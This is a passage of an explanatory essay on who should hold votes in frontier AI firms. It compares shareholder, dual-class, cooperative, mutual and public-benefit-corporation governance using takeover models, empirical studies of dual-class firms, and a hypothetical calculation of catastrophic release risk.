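# One share, one vote or one member, one vote: models for governing AI

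## What it means to own a firm and to vote in it

Corporate governance is the set of rules that determine who directs a company and who keeps the money it makes. For most companies, these rules interest investors, managers and their lawyers. More people are interested in how they apply to frontier AI firms, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models, because some of these firms say that what they build could have very large consequences. When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public, KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reported that the company had warned its technology could one day cure cancer or kill up to 8 billion people. Who should have votes in such a firm, and what should entitle them to vote?

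Company law contains the two most common rules for allocating votes. In Delaware, where most large American companies incorporate, the *General Corporation Law* gives each share one vote in a corporation that issues stock, and each member one vote in a corporation that has members and no stock. Both rules are defaults that a company's founders can change in its charter, the founding document that Delaware calls the certificate of incorporation.

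### The two rights of an owner

In *Ownership and Organizational Form*, Yale Law School professor Henry Hansmann (2006) defines a firm's owners as the people who have both the right to control it and the right to its residual earnings. Residual earnings are the income left after the firm has made all the payments fixed by contract, such as wages to workers, interest to lenders, and the price of goods to suppliers.

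The same people usually hold both the right to control a firm and the right to its earnings. Hansmann argues that this is because people who control a firm but cannot keep its earnings have little reason to make those earnings large. The law does allow the two rights to be separated. In a nonprofit, somebody controls the organisation but nobody may take its surplus, so if owning means holding both rights, a nonprofit has no owner (Hansmann adds that one could also call it self-owned). Shareholders in a Delaware company can sign their votes over to a trustee and keep the income from their shares. A charter can also create classes of share with different numbers of votes, known as dual-class stock.

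"Control" in this definition means formal, ultimate control. Shareholders of a big listed company do not run it, and when thousands of people each hold a small fraction of the shares, they may barely use the powers they have. FindLaw, a legal reference site, attributes this to free-riding and the difficulty of coordinating. A small shareholder who studies the management closely does all the work but gets a tiny part of the benefit. Managers then more or less choose themselves. Many writers call this the separation of ownership from control. Hansmann avoids the phrase because, on his definition, someone without control is not an owner. He counts even very passive shareholders as owners as long as they keep the formal right to elect the board.

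Other writers define ownership differently. The blog post *the ownership of firms* (2018) contrasts Hansmann's definition with that of the "property rights" school of economics, which treats control alone as ownership. Some legal scholars deny that shareholders own corporations in any sense. They argue that shareholders own only their shares, because the corporation is a legal person, which nobody can own. Langlois (2026), in *The Corporation as an Evolved Organizational Design*, disagrees and sides with Hansmann, arguing that no contract can foresee everything, so somebody must have the right to decide whatever the contracts leave open, and whoever holds that right is the owner.

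The outcome of this dispute matters little for comparing voting rules, since both camps can agree about who elects the board and who gets the surplus. But if owning a firm simply means having the votes and the residual earnings, then "the shareholders own it" is a circular argument for giving them the votes.

### A dairy with four possible owners

Hansmann calls anyone who transacts with a firm a patron, including its suppliers, lenders, workers and customers. Nearly all firms belong to some group of their patrons, and which group can vary more than most people expect.

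Suppose a dairy takes in $10 million a year from cheese. It pays farmers $5 million for milk, workers $2 million in wages, and another $2 million for interest, energy and transport, which leaves $1 million. If outside investors own the dairy, they divide the $1 million according to their shares. If the farmers own it, they divide it according to how much milk each delivered, so a farm that supplied a fifth of the milk receives $200,000 on top of what it was paid for the milk. If the workers owned it, they might divide the money by hours or wages, and if the customers owned it, they would get a rebate in proportion to their purchases. The cheese, equipment and staff could be the same in all four cases.

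Farmer-owned dairies are common, and Hansmann used one as his model in a 1988 article, which the blog post *Investor-owned firms as cooperatives* (2014) quotes at length. The dairy pays its members a price fixed in advance, low enough that it will almost certainly make a profit, and distributes the profit at the end of the year. Only farmers who sell it milk can vote, either with one vote each or with votes in proportion to their milk. The dairy may also buy from farmers who are not members, but they get only the fixed price. Members who put in capital typically receive preferred stock, with a capped dividend and no vote. Hansmann says the cooperative could in principle borrow all the money it needs. In practice, the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) describes dairy cooperatives as both controlled and financed by their members, who supply the equity.

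Hansmann then describes the ordinary business corporation as a cooperative whose members supply money instead of milk. On this account, shareholders lend the firm money at a fixed interest rate, which by convention is zero, until the firm dissolves. They periodically divide the profit in proportion to what each has lent, and they vote in the same proportion. Banks and bondholders are like the non-member farmers, because they lend at a market rate and get no vote.

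The comparison is useful because it corrects the impression that investors are a firm's natural owners and that everyone else can only make requests of them. It does not show that investors are the wrong owners. In his larger theory, Hansmann seeks to explain why one group of patrons so often ends up owning the firm by weighing the costs of dealing with a firm by contract against the costs of owning it. Someone who neither lends to the dairy nor trades with it could in theory own it too, but Hansmann notes that firms with such owners are rare.

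### What owners' votes decide

Owners of a company vote on few things, mainly who sits on the board of directors. Delaware requires an election of directors every year, either at a meeting or, under some conditions, by written consent. Owners also vote on certain major decisions, including mergers, dissolution and most changes to the charter. Delaware Corporate Law's *The Delaware Way*, a state government page, explains that such transactions need approval from both the stockholders and the board. In practice, the owners' vote on a merger is therefore a veto over a plan the directors have already adopted.

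Control of the board also depends on how votes are counted. Under Delaware's default, each share carries one vote for every open seat, and the candidates with the most votes win. A holder with 51 per cent of the votes can therefore fill the entire board, and a holder with 49 per cent may elect nobody. A charter can instead allow cumulative voting, which lets shareholders give all their votes to one candidate. With nine seats to fill and 100 shares outstanding, a holder of 11 shares can then give 99 votes to one candidate. The other 89 shares carry 801 votes, or 89 per candidate if their holders try to win all nine seats, so the minority holder elects one director. In general, winning one seat on a board of *n* directors under cumulative voting takes just over 1/(*n*+1) of the shares, provided all the seats are filled in the same election.

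The board and the managers it appoints decide everything else. The Delaware Code puts the business and affairs of every corporation under the direction of its board, unless the charter or the statute provides otherwise. Shareholders do not set the price of the cheese or pick the head of the factory. In an AI firm, they would not normally vote on when to release a model, how much computing power to use for safety testing or whether to accept a military contract. Shareholders can elect directors who will decide these things the way shareholders want, and replace directors who don't.

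Contracts and the law further limit what owners can decide by vote. A dairy's new owners cannot vote to pay less for milk that the dairy has already agreed to buy, or to exempt it from food safety rules. In an AI firm, a vote gives its holder a say in the decisions that contracts and regulation leave open, and there are many of these because the industry moves fast. But one vote in fifty million gives a person very little protection, and a contract or statute may give real protection even to people who have no vote.

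### Four grounds for having a vote

Votes in a firm can rest on at least four grounds:

- capital: votes follow the money a person has put in, as under one share, one vote
- membership: each member has one vote, whatever the member's stake
- volume of business: votes follow how much a person sells to the firm or buys from it
- appointment as a mission guardian: a trust, foundation or nonprofit can choose directors in order to protect a stated purpose.

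The same member can have very different voting power under each model. For example, a dairy might have 50 member farms, including a large one that delivers 20 per cent of the milk and has provided 5 per cent of the capital. That farm would have 5 per cent of the votes if votes were allocated by capital, 2 per cent if each member had one vote, and 20 per cent if votes were allocated by milk delivered. It would have no vote if a foundation appointed the directors.

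Allocating votes by capital, membership or volume tends to leave out the same people. A family downstream living with the dairy's waste water is not a patron, so it would have no vote under any of these rules unless the dairy opened membership to its neighbours. Economists call harm to people outside a firm's transactions an externality. The families of an AI firm's users may be in the same position, as may people who have never used its products. A mission guardian can take up their interests if its founding documents provide for it, but the people it is meant to protect usually do not choose it and cannot remove it.

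Hansmann and Ellerman also disagree about what a vote in a firm is for. Hansmann wrote in 1996 that the ordinary company is already a kind of democracy in which investors vote, and that handing it to its workers would take the vote from investors and still leave customers without one. Ellerman replies in *Fallacies of Corporate Analysis* (2020) that management gives orders only to employees. By Hansmann's reasoning, he says, one could complain that the American Revolution disenfranchised the English and did nothing for the French. Ellerman has the stronger argument if votes belong to the people under a firm's authority. But if votes are meant to protect whoever would otherwise do badly out of dealing with the firm, workers are only one of several groups with a possible claim to them. Ellerman's principle would also give the votes in an AI firm to its staff, which would not do much for the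 general public.

Five legal forms put these grounds into practice. The entries below give the usual arrangement, and charters depart from it in many ways.

| Form | Who votes | Who receives the residual earnings | Can votes be sold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholder company | Shareholders, one vote per share | Shareholders, in proportion to their shares | Yes, along with the share |
| Dual-class company | Shareholders, but one class (often the founders') has more votes per share | Shareholders, usually the same amount per share in every class | Ordinary shares, yes; high-vote shares often lose their extra votes on sale |
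| Cooperative | Members, usually one vote each, sometimes by volume of business | Members, by volume of business | Usually not; the vote ends with membership |
| Mutual (an insurer or savings institution without outside shareholders) | Policyholders or depositors | Policyholders or depositors, through dividends, better rates or larger reserves | No; the vote ends with the policy or account |
| Firm controlled by a nonprofit | The nonprofit, through its power to appoint directors; other investors may have some votes | Investors and the nonprofit, which cannot pass its part on to private owners | Investors' shares, often; the nonprofit's control only if its charter and the law allow |

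In *Exit, Voice, and Liability*, Hansmann and Kraakman treat owners' control and owners' right to withdraw as separate dimensions of an organisation. A dairy farmer can generally leave a cooperative by selling milk elsewhere, while a shareholder cannot ask the company for the money back and has to find a buyer, who takes over the vote. A wealthy buyer can therefore accumulate votes in a shareholder company but generally not in a cooperative. However, a cooperative can issue transferable shares. Mikami (2016) finds that a cooperative that does this is more similar to a capitalist firm than different from one, but that it keeps its basic character as long as its owners are its suppliers or customers.

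### The public benefit corporation

A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Despite the name, the public has no control over it. Delaware's version changes what directors must consider but not the voting rules. Shareholders elect the board as they would in any other company, unless the charter says otherwise.

A public benefit corporation differs from an ordinary Delaware corporation in its directors' duties. In an ordinary corporation, directors manage for the long-term benefit of the stockholders and consider other groups only as a means to that end. When control is changing hands, they may have to seek the highest price reasonably available and disregard everything else. Law360's *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (2026) reports that a Delaware court called the standard for public benefit corporations "slightly different".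 Under the Delaware Code, their directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in the charter.

Shareholders also control the enforcement of this duty. Under the same statute, directors owe no duty to outsiders on account of those outsiders' interest in the public benefit. Delaware Statutes' *Suits to enforce the requirements of § 365(a) of this title* restricts lawsuits over the balancing duty to shareholders who together hold at least 2 per cent of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. For a listed company worth $1 trillion, 2 per cent would be $20 billion, so the $2 million test would apply and a fairly small fund could meet it. The form allows directors to put safety or some other public aim ahead of profit and requires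 them to consider that aim, but how they use this permission will depend heavily on who appoints them.

### Control, profits and the values of a model

Demands for a public say over AI often conflate control of a firm, meaning votes for its directors, with a share in its profits, though a firm can grant the two separately. Under Anthropic's planned share structure, the special shares of its founders and its independent trust carry votes but no economic rights, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. A government that wanted citizens to gain from AI could instead give them non-voting shares, or tax the firm and distribute the money, but neither measure would let citizens stop a dangerous product.

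The third is whose values determine what the firm's models refuse to do and how they treat contested moral or political questions. Votes affect this only indirectly. Owners elect directors, who appoint managers, who approve the policies on which staff train the model, and the training may not produce the behaviour the policies describe. A firm tightly controlled by its founders could survey a million people about how its model should behave and train it on their answers, while a cooperative with a million members could leave the matter to a dozen engineers. Someone mainly worried about the model's political slant may achieve more through a rule about training and disclosure than by voting for the board. But the power to halt a project, sell the company or dismiss its leadership does depend on the votes.

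## Votes in proportion to capital, and shares with extra votes

The best-known defence of one share, one vote comes from two American legal scholars, Easterbrook and Fischel (1983), in *Voting in Corporate Law*. They argued that votes should go to the people who gain or lose most from a company's decisions, in proportion to what each of them has at stake. The argument has five steps:

1. Contracts cannot settle everything in advance, so somebody in a firm needs the power to make discretionary decisions.
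2. Workers, lenders and suppliers agree their payments beforehand. As long as the firm can pay its bills, they receive the same amount whether a decision turns out well or badly.
3. Shareholders receive the residual earnings, so the gain from a good decision and the loss from a bad one both fall on them.
4. People choose better when they bear the results of their choices, which makes shareholders the right group to decide.
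5. The same goes for each individual shareholder. Someone with 10 per cent of the earnings and 60 per cent of the votes is mostly playing with other people's money, so votes should match stakes.

Some of these steps are only approximately true. A worker whose skills are worth little elsewhere can lose a lot when a firm shrinks. When a firm is close to bankruptcy, a reckless gamble may threaten its lenders more than its shareholders, who would keep the gains and have little left to lose. But in a healthy company, it is roughly true that shareholders gain or lose more from an ordinary business decision than anyone else who deals with the company.

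Easterbrook and Fischel also qualify their claim that shareholders have the right incentives by putting "collective choice problems to one side". Those problems, such as free-riding by small shareholders, are hard to set aside. Grossman and Hart (1987), in *One Share/One Vote and the Market for Corporate Control*, add that a conflict between managers and shareholders is mainly a reason to tie managers' pay to profits, which companies can do under any distribution of votes. In their view, votes matter mostly because a single buyer can collect enough of them to replace the management, so the question is which buyers succeed.

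### Who wins a takeover

Grossman and Hart separate two kinds of benefit from running a company. Security benefits are the value of the company's shares, which all shareholders receive. Private benefits go only to whoever is in control, and include perks, savings for another business the controller owns and, in bad cases, money diverted from the company. A buyer who would run the company worse may still be able to afford it, because the private benefits help to pay for the purchase.

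Suppose a company is worth 100 under its present managers and would be worth 90 under a rival, who would also gain 4 privately. The takeover would destroy 6 in total, so it should not happen. The small shareholders all side with the managers, which means the rival has to buy a majority of the votes.

Under one share, one vote, the rival needs half the shares. These are worth 50 with the current managers in place, and other investors would pay that much to keep the rival out, so the rival has to offer at least 50. In return, it would get shares worth 45 under its control and a private gain of 4, so it would lose at least 1 and the bid fails.

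Now suppose the company's charter puts all the votes on a class of shares with 10 per cent of the earnings. The rival can buy the whole class for 10 and gets 9 plus 4, a profit of 3, so the bid succeeds. The people who sold their voting shares lose nothing. The people with non-voting shares had 90 and now have 81, and they had no say in the matter. (The rival could do even better by buying only half the voting class, which would cost 5 and bring in 4.5 plus 4.)

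In general, a harmful bid pays when

*s* × (fall in the company's value) < the rival's private gain,

where *s* is the fraction of the earnings that the rival has to buy in order to win. In the example the value falls by 10 and the private gain is 4, so the bid pays whenever *s* is below 0.4. Under one share, one vote and majority rule, *s* is one half. Grossman and Hart prove that any other way of attaching votes to shares makes *s* smaller. If some votes come with a lot of earnings, others must come with few, and a buyer can pick up the cheap ones.

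One share, one vote still lets some bad bids succeed. If the rival's private gain were 6, it could pay 50 for half the shares and get back 51. A charter could stop this by requiring a buyer to acquire every share, but then the managers could block a good takeover by buying a few shares themselves. Grossman and Hart give the example of a company worth 50 under managers who gain 2 privately, and 55 under a buyer who would gain 9. If control requires 90 per cent of the votes, the managers need to buy only the remaining 10 per cent, so they can offer a price equivalent to 70 for the whole company, while the buyer can offer at most 65. Under majority rule, the buyer can offer up to 73 and the managers only 54.

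The same paper also gives a case in which shareholders do better when votes are separated from earnings. A buyer would raise the company's value from 10 to 100 and gain 1.1 privately, while the managers gain 1 from staying. Under one share, one vote, the managers cannot compete, and shareholders receive 100. If votes and earnings are on separate shares, the managers can afford to bid for the votes alone. This forces the buyer to pay about 1 for half the votes, so shareholders receive 101. Grossman and Hart therefore recommend one share, one vote only under certain assumptions, chiefly that the buyer's private benefits are likely to be small. They think the law usually keeps these benefits small, at least in widely held companies.

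Harris and Raviv (1988), in *Corporate Governance*, find conditions under which one share, one vote with simple majority rule is best for society. But they also find that an entrepreneur would choose to issue one security with all the votes and another with all the earnings, if that were legal. Harris and Raviv (1989), in *The Design of Securities*, conclude that a single class of voting security is optimal when contestants for control will pursue it even at the expense of the firm's value. If the 1988 result is right, unequal votes may be inefficient even when founders freely choose them and investors accept them.

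More recent theorists have viewed unequal votes more favorably. The survey *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms* (Adams and Ferreira, 2026) describes several models, one of them co-written by Ferreira, in which separating votes from earnings makes good takeovers easier. Suppose a founder owns a controlling block of shares and a more capable buyer makes an offer. The founder knows more than the buyer about what the company is worth under its present management and uses this to hold out for a higher price, so a sale that would benefit both sides can fall through. If control comes with fewer shares, the two sides have less to bargain over.

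These models disagree partly because they start from different situations. Grossman and Hart consider a company with thousands of small shareholders, whereas the founder in the newer model already has control. The second is closer to how companies use extra votes in practice. Grossman and Hart cite a 1985 study by DeAngelo and DeAngelo that found 78 publicly traded American companies with unequal votes. In most companies that departed from one share, one vote, the people in charge had enough votes to block any change of control.

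### The wedge

In a typical dual-class company, the public's shares have one vote each and the insiders' shares have ten, but every share has the same claim on earnings. A founder can therefore sell most of the company and still control it.

With ten votes per high-vote share, one person can control a company while owning less than a tenth of its shares. Suppose they hold all the high-vote shares and no others. If these make up a fraction *x* of all shares, the holder has 10*x* votes against 1 − *x* for everyone else, and has a majority when 10*x* > 1 − *x*, which means *x* is more than 1/11, or about 9.1 per cent. In a company with 1,100 shares, 101 high-vote shares have 1,010 votes and the other 999 shares have 999. With *k* votes per high-vote share the threshold is 1/(*k* + 1), so twenty votes a share lowers it to below 5 per cent.

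The wedge is a holder's share of the votes minus their share of the earnings. At the 1/11 threshold it is about 41 percentage points. SpaceX had a similar wedge when it listed in June 2026. Elon Musk had about 42 per cent of the earnings and more than 80 per cent of the votes, according to Adams and Ferreira. At Anthropic, the founders' special share has 50.1 per cent of the vote but no claim on earnings, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

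When the wedge is large, the person in control bears little of the cost of a bad decision. Suppose a founder with 1/11 of the equity can have the company sign a contract that costs it $110 million and brings $20 million to another business the founder owns. The founder loses $10 million on the shares but comes out $10 million ahead overall, while the other shareholders lose $100 million. A founder who owned half the equity would lose $55 million on the shares and turn the deal down. The takeover inequality applies here too, with *s* now standing for the founder's own share of the earnings. Courts may strike down a deal as blatant as this one, but they are much less likely to interfere with an overpriced acquisition or a pet project.

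### Founders' reasons for keeping control

Founders usually defend extra votes by saying that outsiders cannot tell a long-term investment from a waste of money. A company may need to spend heavily for years on something whose value only its managers can judge. Meanwhile, its share price may fall, and an activist fund or a hostile buyer may try to replace the management just before the investment pays off. Extra votes remove this threat. *The Rise of Dual-Class Stock IPOs* (2021) reports that founder control is more common in younger companies with more valuable patents, and suggests that founders use extra votes to commit their companies to a long-term strategy. Such a commitment may also reassure employees deciding whether to build their careers around the founder's plans.

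Musk made a similar argument at Tesla, which has only one class of share. He said he did not feel comfortable "building a robot army" if the firms that advise funds on how to vote could get him ousted. People worried about such an army might instead want shareholders to be able to remove him.

Founders can also point out that nobody has to buy their shares. If investors dislike having few votes, they will pay less for the shares, and the founders will bear that cost when they sell. If the law banned unequal votes, some founders might raise less money from the public, or keep their companies private, which would leave ordinary investors unable to buy shares in them.

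Most of these arguments are about young companies. Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel, two legal scholars whose work Adams and Ferreira discuss, object mainly to making the extra votes permanent. A founder who was the best person to run a company at 30 may not be at 60. Founders also tend to sell shares as they get older, so the gap between their share of the votes and their share of the equity grows while the reasons for it get weaker. Shareholders can't count on founders to give up their extra votes once the arrangement stops working. For example, a founder with 10 per cent of the equity would gain $100 million if accepting one share, one vote made the company $1 billion more valuable. If control is worth $150 million to the founder in pay, status and favours, the founder will refuse.

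Bebchuk and Kastiel therefore favour sunset clauses, which turn high-vote shares into ordinary ones after a set time unless the other shareholders agree to an extension. Kim and Michaely (2019) found that two-thirds of the dual-class companies they studied had some kind of sunset clause. But most of these clauses apply only when the controller sells or transfers shares, so the controller can avoid triggering them. Of the companies that listed with two classes of shares between 1994 and 2015, only 15 per cent had merged the two classes by the end of the study.

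The evidence that extra votes keep bad chief executives in their jobs is weaker than one might expect. Adams and Ferreira report a study by Aran, Broughman and Pollman (2025), who matched each of 79 venture-backed dual-class companies with two similar single-class ones. The median chief executive lasted 5.6 years after listing in the dual-class companies and 4.4 in the others. Takeovers accounted for the whole difference, since buyers acquired 32 per cent of the single-class companies and only 16 per cent of the dual-class ones. Boards replaced chief executives at nearly the same rate in both groups, about 7 per cent a year. So extra votes seem to make a company harder to buy, at least in this small sample, though an older study of 142 companies that switched to two classes found that they were acquired as often as comparable companies. These figures also do not measure the control of a founder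 who steps down as chief executive but still chooses the successor.

### Are dual-class companies worth less?

It is hard to test the case for one share, one vote by comparing companies that follow it with companies that do not, because companies choose their own share structures. If dual-class companies are worth less, the cause could be the extra votes, or it could be that families who insist on extra votes also tend to run certain kinds of business.

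Gompers, Ishii and Metrick (2010), in *Extreme Governance*, compiled a comprehensive list of American dual-class companies from 1995 to 2002. These were about 6 per cent of the companies in a standard database, and their insiders held on average 60 per cent of the votes and 40 per cent of the earnings. Because the two shares differed, Gompers and colleagues could separately estimate the effect of each on company value, measured by Tobin's q, the ratio of a company's market value to the value of its assets. They found that companies were worth more when insiders had a larger share of the earnings, and less when insiders had a larger share of the votes.

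To deal with the problem of choice, they then used facts from the time of listing that predict whether a company has two classes of shares, such as whether it bears a person's name. The estimates stayed about the same size but became less certain. Adams and Ferreira doubt that this method works, because a company named after a person probably has its founder or the founder's family involved, which may affect its value directly. They also note that under this method the effect of insiders' votes is barely statistically significant, while the effect of insiders' share of earnings generally remains significant. If that is right, outside shareholders should perhaps worry less about how many votes insiders have than about how little of the company insiders own.

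Masulis, Wang and Xie (2009), in *Agency Problems at Dual-Class Companies*, used the same list to look for ways in which insiders might be costing shareholders money. Their largest sample covers 503 companies from 1995 to 2003, with insiders holding 67 per cent of the votes and 39 per cent of the earnings on average. They calculated the ratio of the two and looked at what happened when it rose by one standard deviation:

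- An extra dollar of cash in the company added 8 cents less to its value for ordinary shareholders, presumably because they expected insiders to waste some of it.
- The chief executive's pay was about $1.05 million a year higher. The average was $3.5 million.
- When the company announced an acquisition, the return on its ordinary shares over five days was about 1 percentage point lower.

Companies with a higher ratio were also less likely to drop acquisitions that the market disliked. These findings are consistent with each other and show how a wedge might hurt shareholders in practice, but they are correlations. The study also has the same ambiguity as Gompers and colleagues' work, because the ratio can rise either when insiders have more votes or when they own less of the company. Both samples come from a period when media companies and family firms were much more prominent than founder-led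 technology firms among dual-class companies.

Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste (2024), summarised by Adams and Ferreira, provide the best evidence on how the effect changes over time. They studied 695 dual-class companies that listed between 1980 and 2019, and matched 563 of them with single-class companies of similar size, industry and profitability. At the end of the year of listing, the dual-class companies were worth more, with an average q of 3.20 against 2.81. After controlling for other differences, the researchers found that this advantage lasted about six years, shrinking over that time. From the seventh year, the dual-class companies were worth less, by about 0.2 in q.

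Two details support Bebchuk and Kastiel's account. The early advantage appeared only in companies run by relatively young founders, under about 49. The later discount was concentrated in companies whose wedge had grown. Over the first eight years, insiders' average equity fell from 44 to 34 per cent, and the average wedge rose from 15 to 23 percentage points. This study is also descriptive, and companies in high demand when they list may get both high prices and favourable terms for their founders.

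Stock market reactions support this. Kim and Michaely, who studied 920 dual-class companies over 45 years, found that when a young company announced a switch to two classes, its shares rose by about 3.5 per cent relative to the market, whereas mature companies' shares fell. When a mature company announced that it was merging its classes, its shares rose by 4.4 per cent, while young companies saw no gain. Companies choose when to make such announcements, but they had no choice in 1934, when the Belgian parliament abolished dual-class shares. Moortgat and colleagues (2025) found that shareholders gained in companies that had adopted two classes later in their lives, and lost slightly in companies that had had them from the start. Whether two classes are good for outside investors therefore probably depends on the company's age, and a permanent rule for or against them will be wrong for some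 companies some of the time.

### What listing returns can show

Dual-class companies have become much more common. Ritter (2026), in *Initial Public Offerings*, counts 90 operating companies that listed in the United States in 2025. Of these, 37 (41 per cent) had more than one class of share, compared with an average of 10 per cent since 1980. Among the 31 technology companies that listed in 2025, 15 had more than one class.

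Ritter also calculates how shares performed over the three years after the first day of trading, or up to the end of 2025 for the latest companies. The last column compares each company with others of similar size and ratio of book value to market value.

| Companies that listed in 1980–2024 | Number | Average return | Relative to the market | Relative to similar companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
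| Technology, dual-class | 309 | 42.7% | +13.8% | +18.6% |
| Technology, single-class | 3,025 | 19.7% | −15.4% | −2.4% |
| Other, dual-class | 615 | 22.9% | −17.1% | −12.1% |
| Other, single-class | 5,304 | 17.0% | −25.8% | −13.8% |

Dual-class technology companies did very well by this measure, and Lichtenberg cites the figure in his article on Anthropic's listing. But the companies' promise could explain both the extra votes and the returns, so the figure doesn't show that extra votes improved performance. Founders get to keep extra votes when investors are competing to give them money, and investors compete hardest for promising companies. Consistent with this, *The Rise of Dual-Class Stock IPOs* finds that founders are more likely to keep control when private financing is plentiful.

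The two groups of technology companies also come from different periods. In Ritter's counts, almost half of the dual-class companies listed in 2015 or later, compared with about 7 per cent of the single-class ones. About a fifth of the single-class companies listed in 1999 and 2000, just before technology shares crashed. Comparing each company with the market removes only some of the effect of this difference, because technology shares can move very differently from the rest of the market. Outside technology, where dual-class listings are less recent, the gap relative to similar companies is under 2 percentage points.

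Even without these problems, returns are the wrong measure of whether unequal votes reduce a company's value. If investors expect a founder to waste money, they pay less for the shares on the first day and can earn a normal return afterwards. Smart, Thirumalai and Zutter (2008), also in Adams and Ferreira's survey, found that dual-class companies that listed in the 1990s sold at lower prices relative to their earnings, but their later returns were not unusually low. Three years is also too short to test the case against permanent control, since Cremers and colleagues found a discount only from year seven.

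### When the loss falls on outsiders

All of these studies measure what happens to shareholders. Easterbrook and Fischel argue that shareholders should have the votes because they bear the consequences of decisions, but shareholders bear very little of the consequences of some decisions.

Suppose an AI company is deciding whether to release a model. The release would add $10 billion to the company's value, but it has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe that does $100 trillion of harm to other people, roughly a year of the world's economic output. The expected harm is $100 billion, ten times the gain, so the company should not release the model. But shareholders who care only about the value of their shares would want it released. Even if the company was worth $1 trillion and the catastrophe also destroyed it, their expected loss would be only $1 billion, leaving them $9 billion ahead.

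The numbers are made up, but Anthropic warned of this kind of risk when it filed to sell shares to the public. One share, one vote does not address this problem. It ensures that those who decide care about the company's gain in proportion to their share of it, but here the company's gain is a poor guide to whether the decision is good. Like the rival in the takeover example, the shareholders as a group can profit from a harmful decision because they bear only a small part of the loss.

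The usual remedy is to make companies legally liable for the harm they cause, so that harmful decisions become unprofitable. This works well for a dairy that pollutes a river. But a company worth $1 trillion can pay at most 1 per cent of $100 trillion in damages, so the threat of a lawsuit adds nothing to the threat of losing the company. Regulators could forbid the release in advance if they knew about the risk and had the power to act in time, in which case it would matter much less who has the votes.

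Another answer is that shareholders care about more than the shares of one company. Oliver Hart, the co-author of the takeover model, and Luigi Zingales argued in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017) that shareholders are ordinary people with ethical concerns. They argued that companies should give weight to those concerns where they can avoid a harm more cheaply than shareholders could repair it afterwards. Diversified investors also have a selfish reason to care, because someone who owns a small slice of every listed company gains from the AI company's $10 billion but loses if the catastrophe damages the others.

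Whether this is enough depends on how much of the harm falls on other companies. If they bear a fraction *h* of the total, the expected loss to the rest of the market is *h* × $100 billion. An investor who owns the same slice of every company should oppose the release when this loss is more than $10 billion, or when *h* is above 10 per cent. (Counting the possible loss of the AI company itself lowers the threshold to 9 per cent.) A catastrophe that stopped factories and shut down banks across the world might easily exceed this threshold. One that mainly killed people in poor countries might not, since most of the loss would not show up in share prices. Spreading shares more widely, as Nick Bostrom has proposed for AI companies, would give more of the potential victims a vote, but each person's votes would still depend on how much they owned.

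There are other reasons not to rely too heavily on diversified investors. Many own shares through funds, whose managers cast the votes. Those managers would have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe, which the company probably knows much more about. Even well-informed investors would normally have no direct vote on the release. The investors who buy the most shares in an ambitious company may also be the least worried about it. Adams and Ferreira quote a SpaceX shareholder who was willing to overpay to be "part of the thing". If companies should serve shareholders' wider preferences, they would have to serve that wish too.

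In a dual-class company, diversified investors can be outvoted by a controller, who is often an undiversified founder with most of their wealth in the company. But a founder with control can also turn down the $10 billion to protect people outside the company, even if most shareholders would prefer to take it. With 1/11 of the equity, the founder would lose about $900 million by doing so. Under Grossman and Hart's definitions, the founder's satisfaction at having prevented a catastrophe would count as a private benefit at other shareholders' expense, just as a private jet would. Because of the wedge, the founder bears less of the financial cost of either caution or recklessness, so outsiders' safety depends on what the founder wants, and later on what the next controller wants.

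## One vote for each member: cooperatives and mutuals

In most cooperatives, each member has one vote however much money they have put in, so members can't gain more say by buying more shares, as they could in an ordinary company. *Cooperative identity, values & principles*, adopted in 1995 by the International Cooperative Alliance, the cooperative movement's global body, is the standard statement of this rule. It defines a cooperative as an association of people who join voluntarily to meet common needs through an enterprise they own jointly and control democratically. The second of its seven principles gives members of a "primary" cooperative equal voting rights, but federations, whose members are themselves cooperatives, need only organise themselves "in a democratic manner".

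The International Cooperative Alliance may soon loosen its rule of one member, one vote. In its *ICA Statement on the Cooperative Identity* (2026), a June discussion draft, members "normally" have equal votes, and cooperatives with separate classes of members may choose another democratic arrangement. An earlier Alliance draft, *Revisions to the Statement on the Cooperative Identity*, had no such qualification. The Alliance's members have not yet adopted the new text, and the agenda for their September assembly did not include a vote on it.

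### Joining, sharing the surplus and leaving

Under the 1995 principles, anyone who can use a cooperative's services and accepts the responsibilities of membership may join. Members contribute to its capital and usually receive a limited return on that money, or none. They decide together how to use the surplus, which they can pay out in proportion to each member's transactions with the cooperative, spend on other activities they approve, or add to reserves. At least part of the reserves should be indivisible, meaning that members can never divide that part among themselves.

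Suppose a shop has 10,000 members who have each put in $100. In one year it sells them $20 million of groceries and has a surplus of $600,000. The members vote to put $200,000 into the indivisible reserve and to pay 3 per cent on capital, which costs $30,000. The other $370,000 goes back to them as a rebate of 1.85 per cent on their purchases. A member who spent $4,000 gets a rebate of $74 and a return on capital of $3. If she had put in $1,000 instead of $100, her return on capital would have been $30, but she would have had the same rebate and still only one vote.

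Rules about leaving vary by country and by cooperative. Typically, a departing member gets back the money she paid in and any past surplus the cooperative has recorded in her name, sometimes after a delay. She has no claim on the indivisible reserve. In the example, her purchases added about $40 to the reserve that year, and all of it stays with the cooperative. A shareholder selling shares in an ordinary company would expect the price to include the company's reserves. The cooperative rule stops one generation of members from breaking up a business that earlier generations built, but it also gives members less reason to build up reserves.

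### Who the members are

Cooperatives differ mainly in which group of patrons has the votes:

- In a consumer cooperative, the members are customers. Examples include shops, credit unions and rural electricity suppliers.
- In a producer cooperative, they are independent businesses, often farms, that sell their output or buy their supplies together.
- In a worker cooperative, they are the staff, who usually divide the surplus according to hours or pay.
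- In a mutual, they are policyholders or depositors, who generally join by taking out a policy or opening an account. Most of the capital is profit the mutual has kept from earlier years.

Cooperatives that weight votes by use, as some dairies do, depart from the Alliance's rule but still keep votes separate from capital.

There are about three million cooperatives with a billion members, according to the UN Department of Economic and Social Affairs' *Building a better world* (2025). Worker cooperatives are much rarer than consumer and farming cooperatives, but they are not especially small. *The Performance of Workers Cooperatives* reports that in France in 2007, 55 per cent of worker cooperatives had fewer than ten employees, compared with about 80 per cent of all firms with employees.

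### Do workers have a right to vote?

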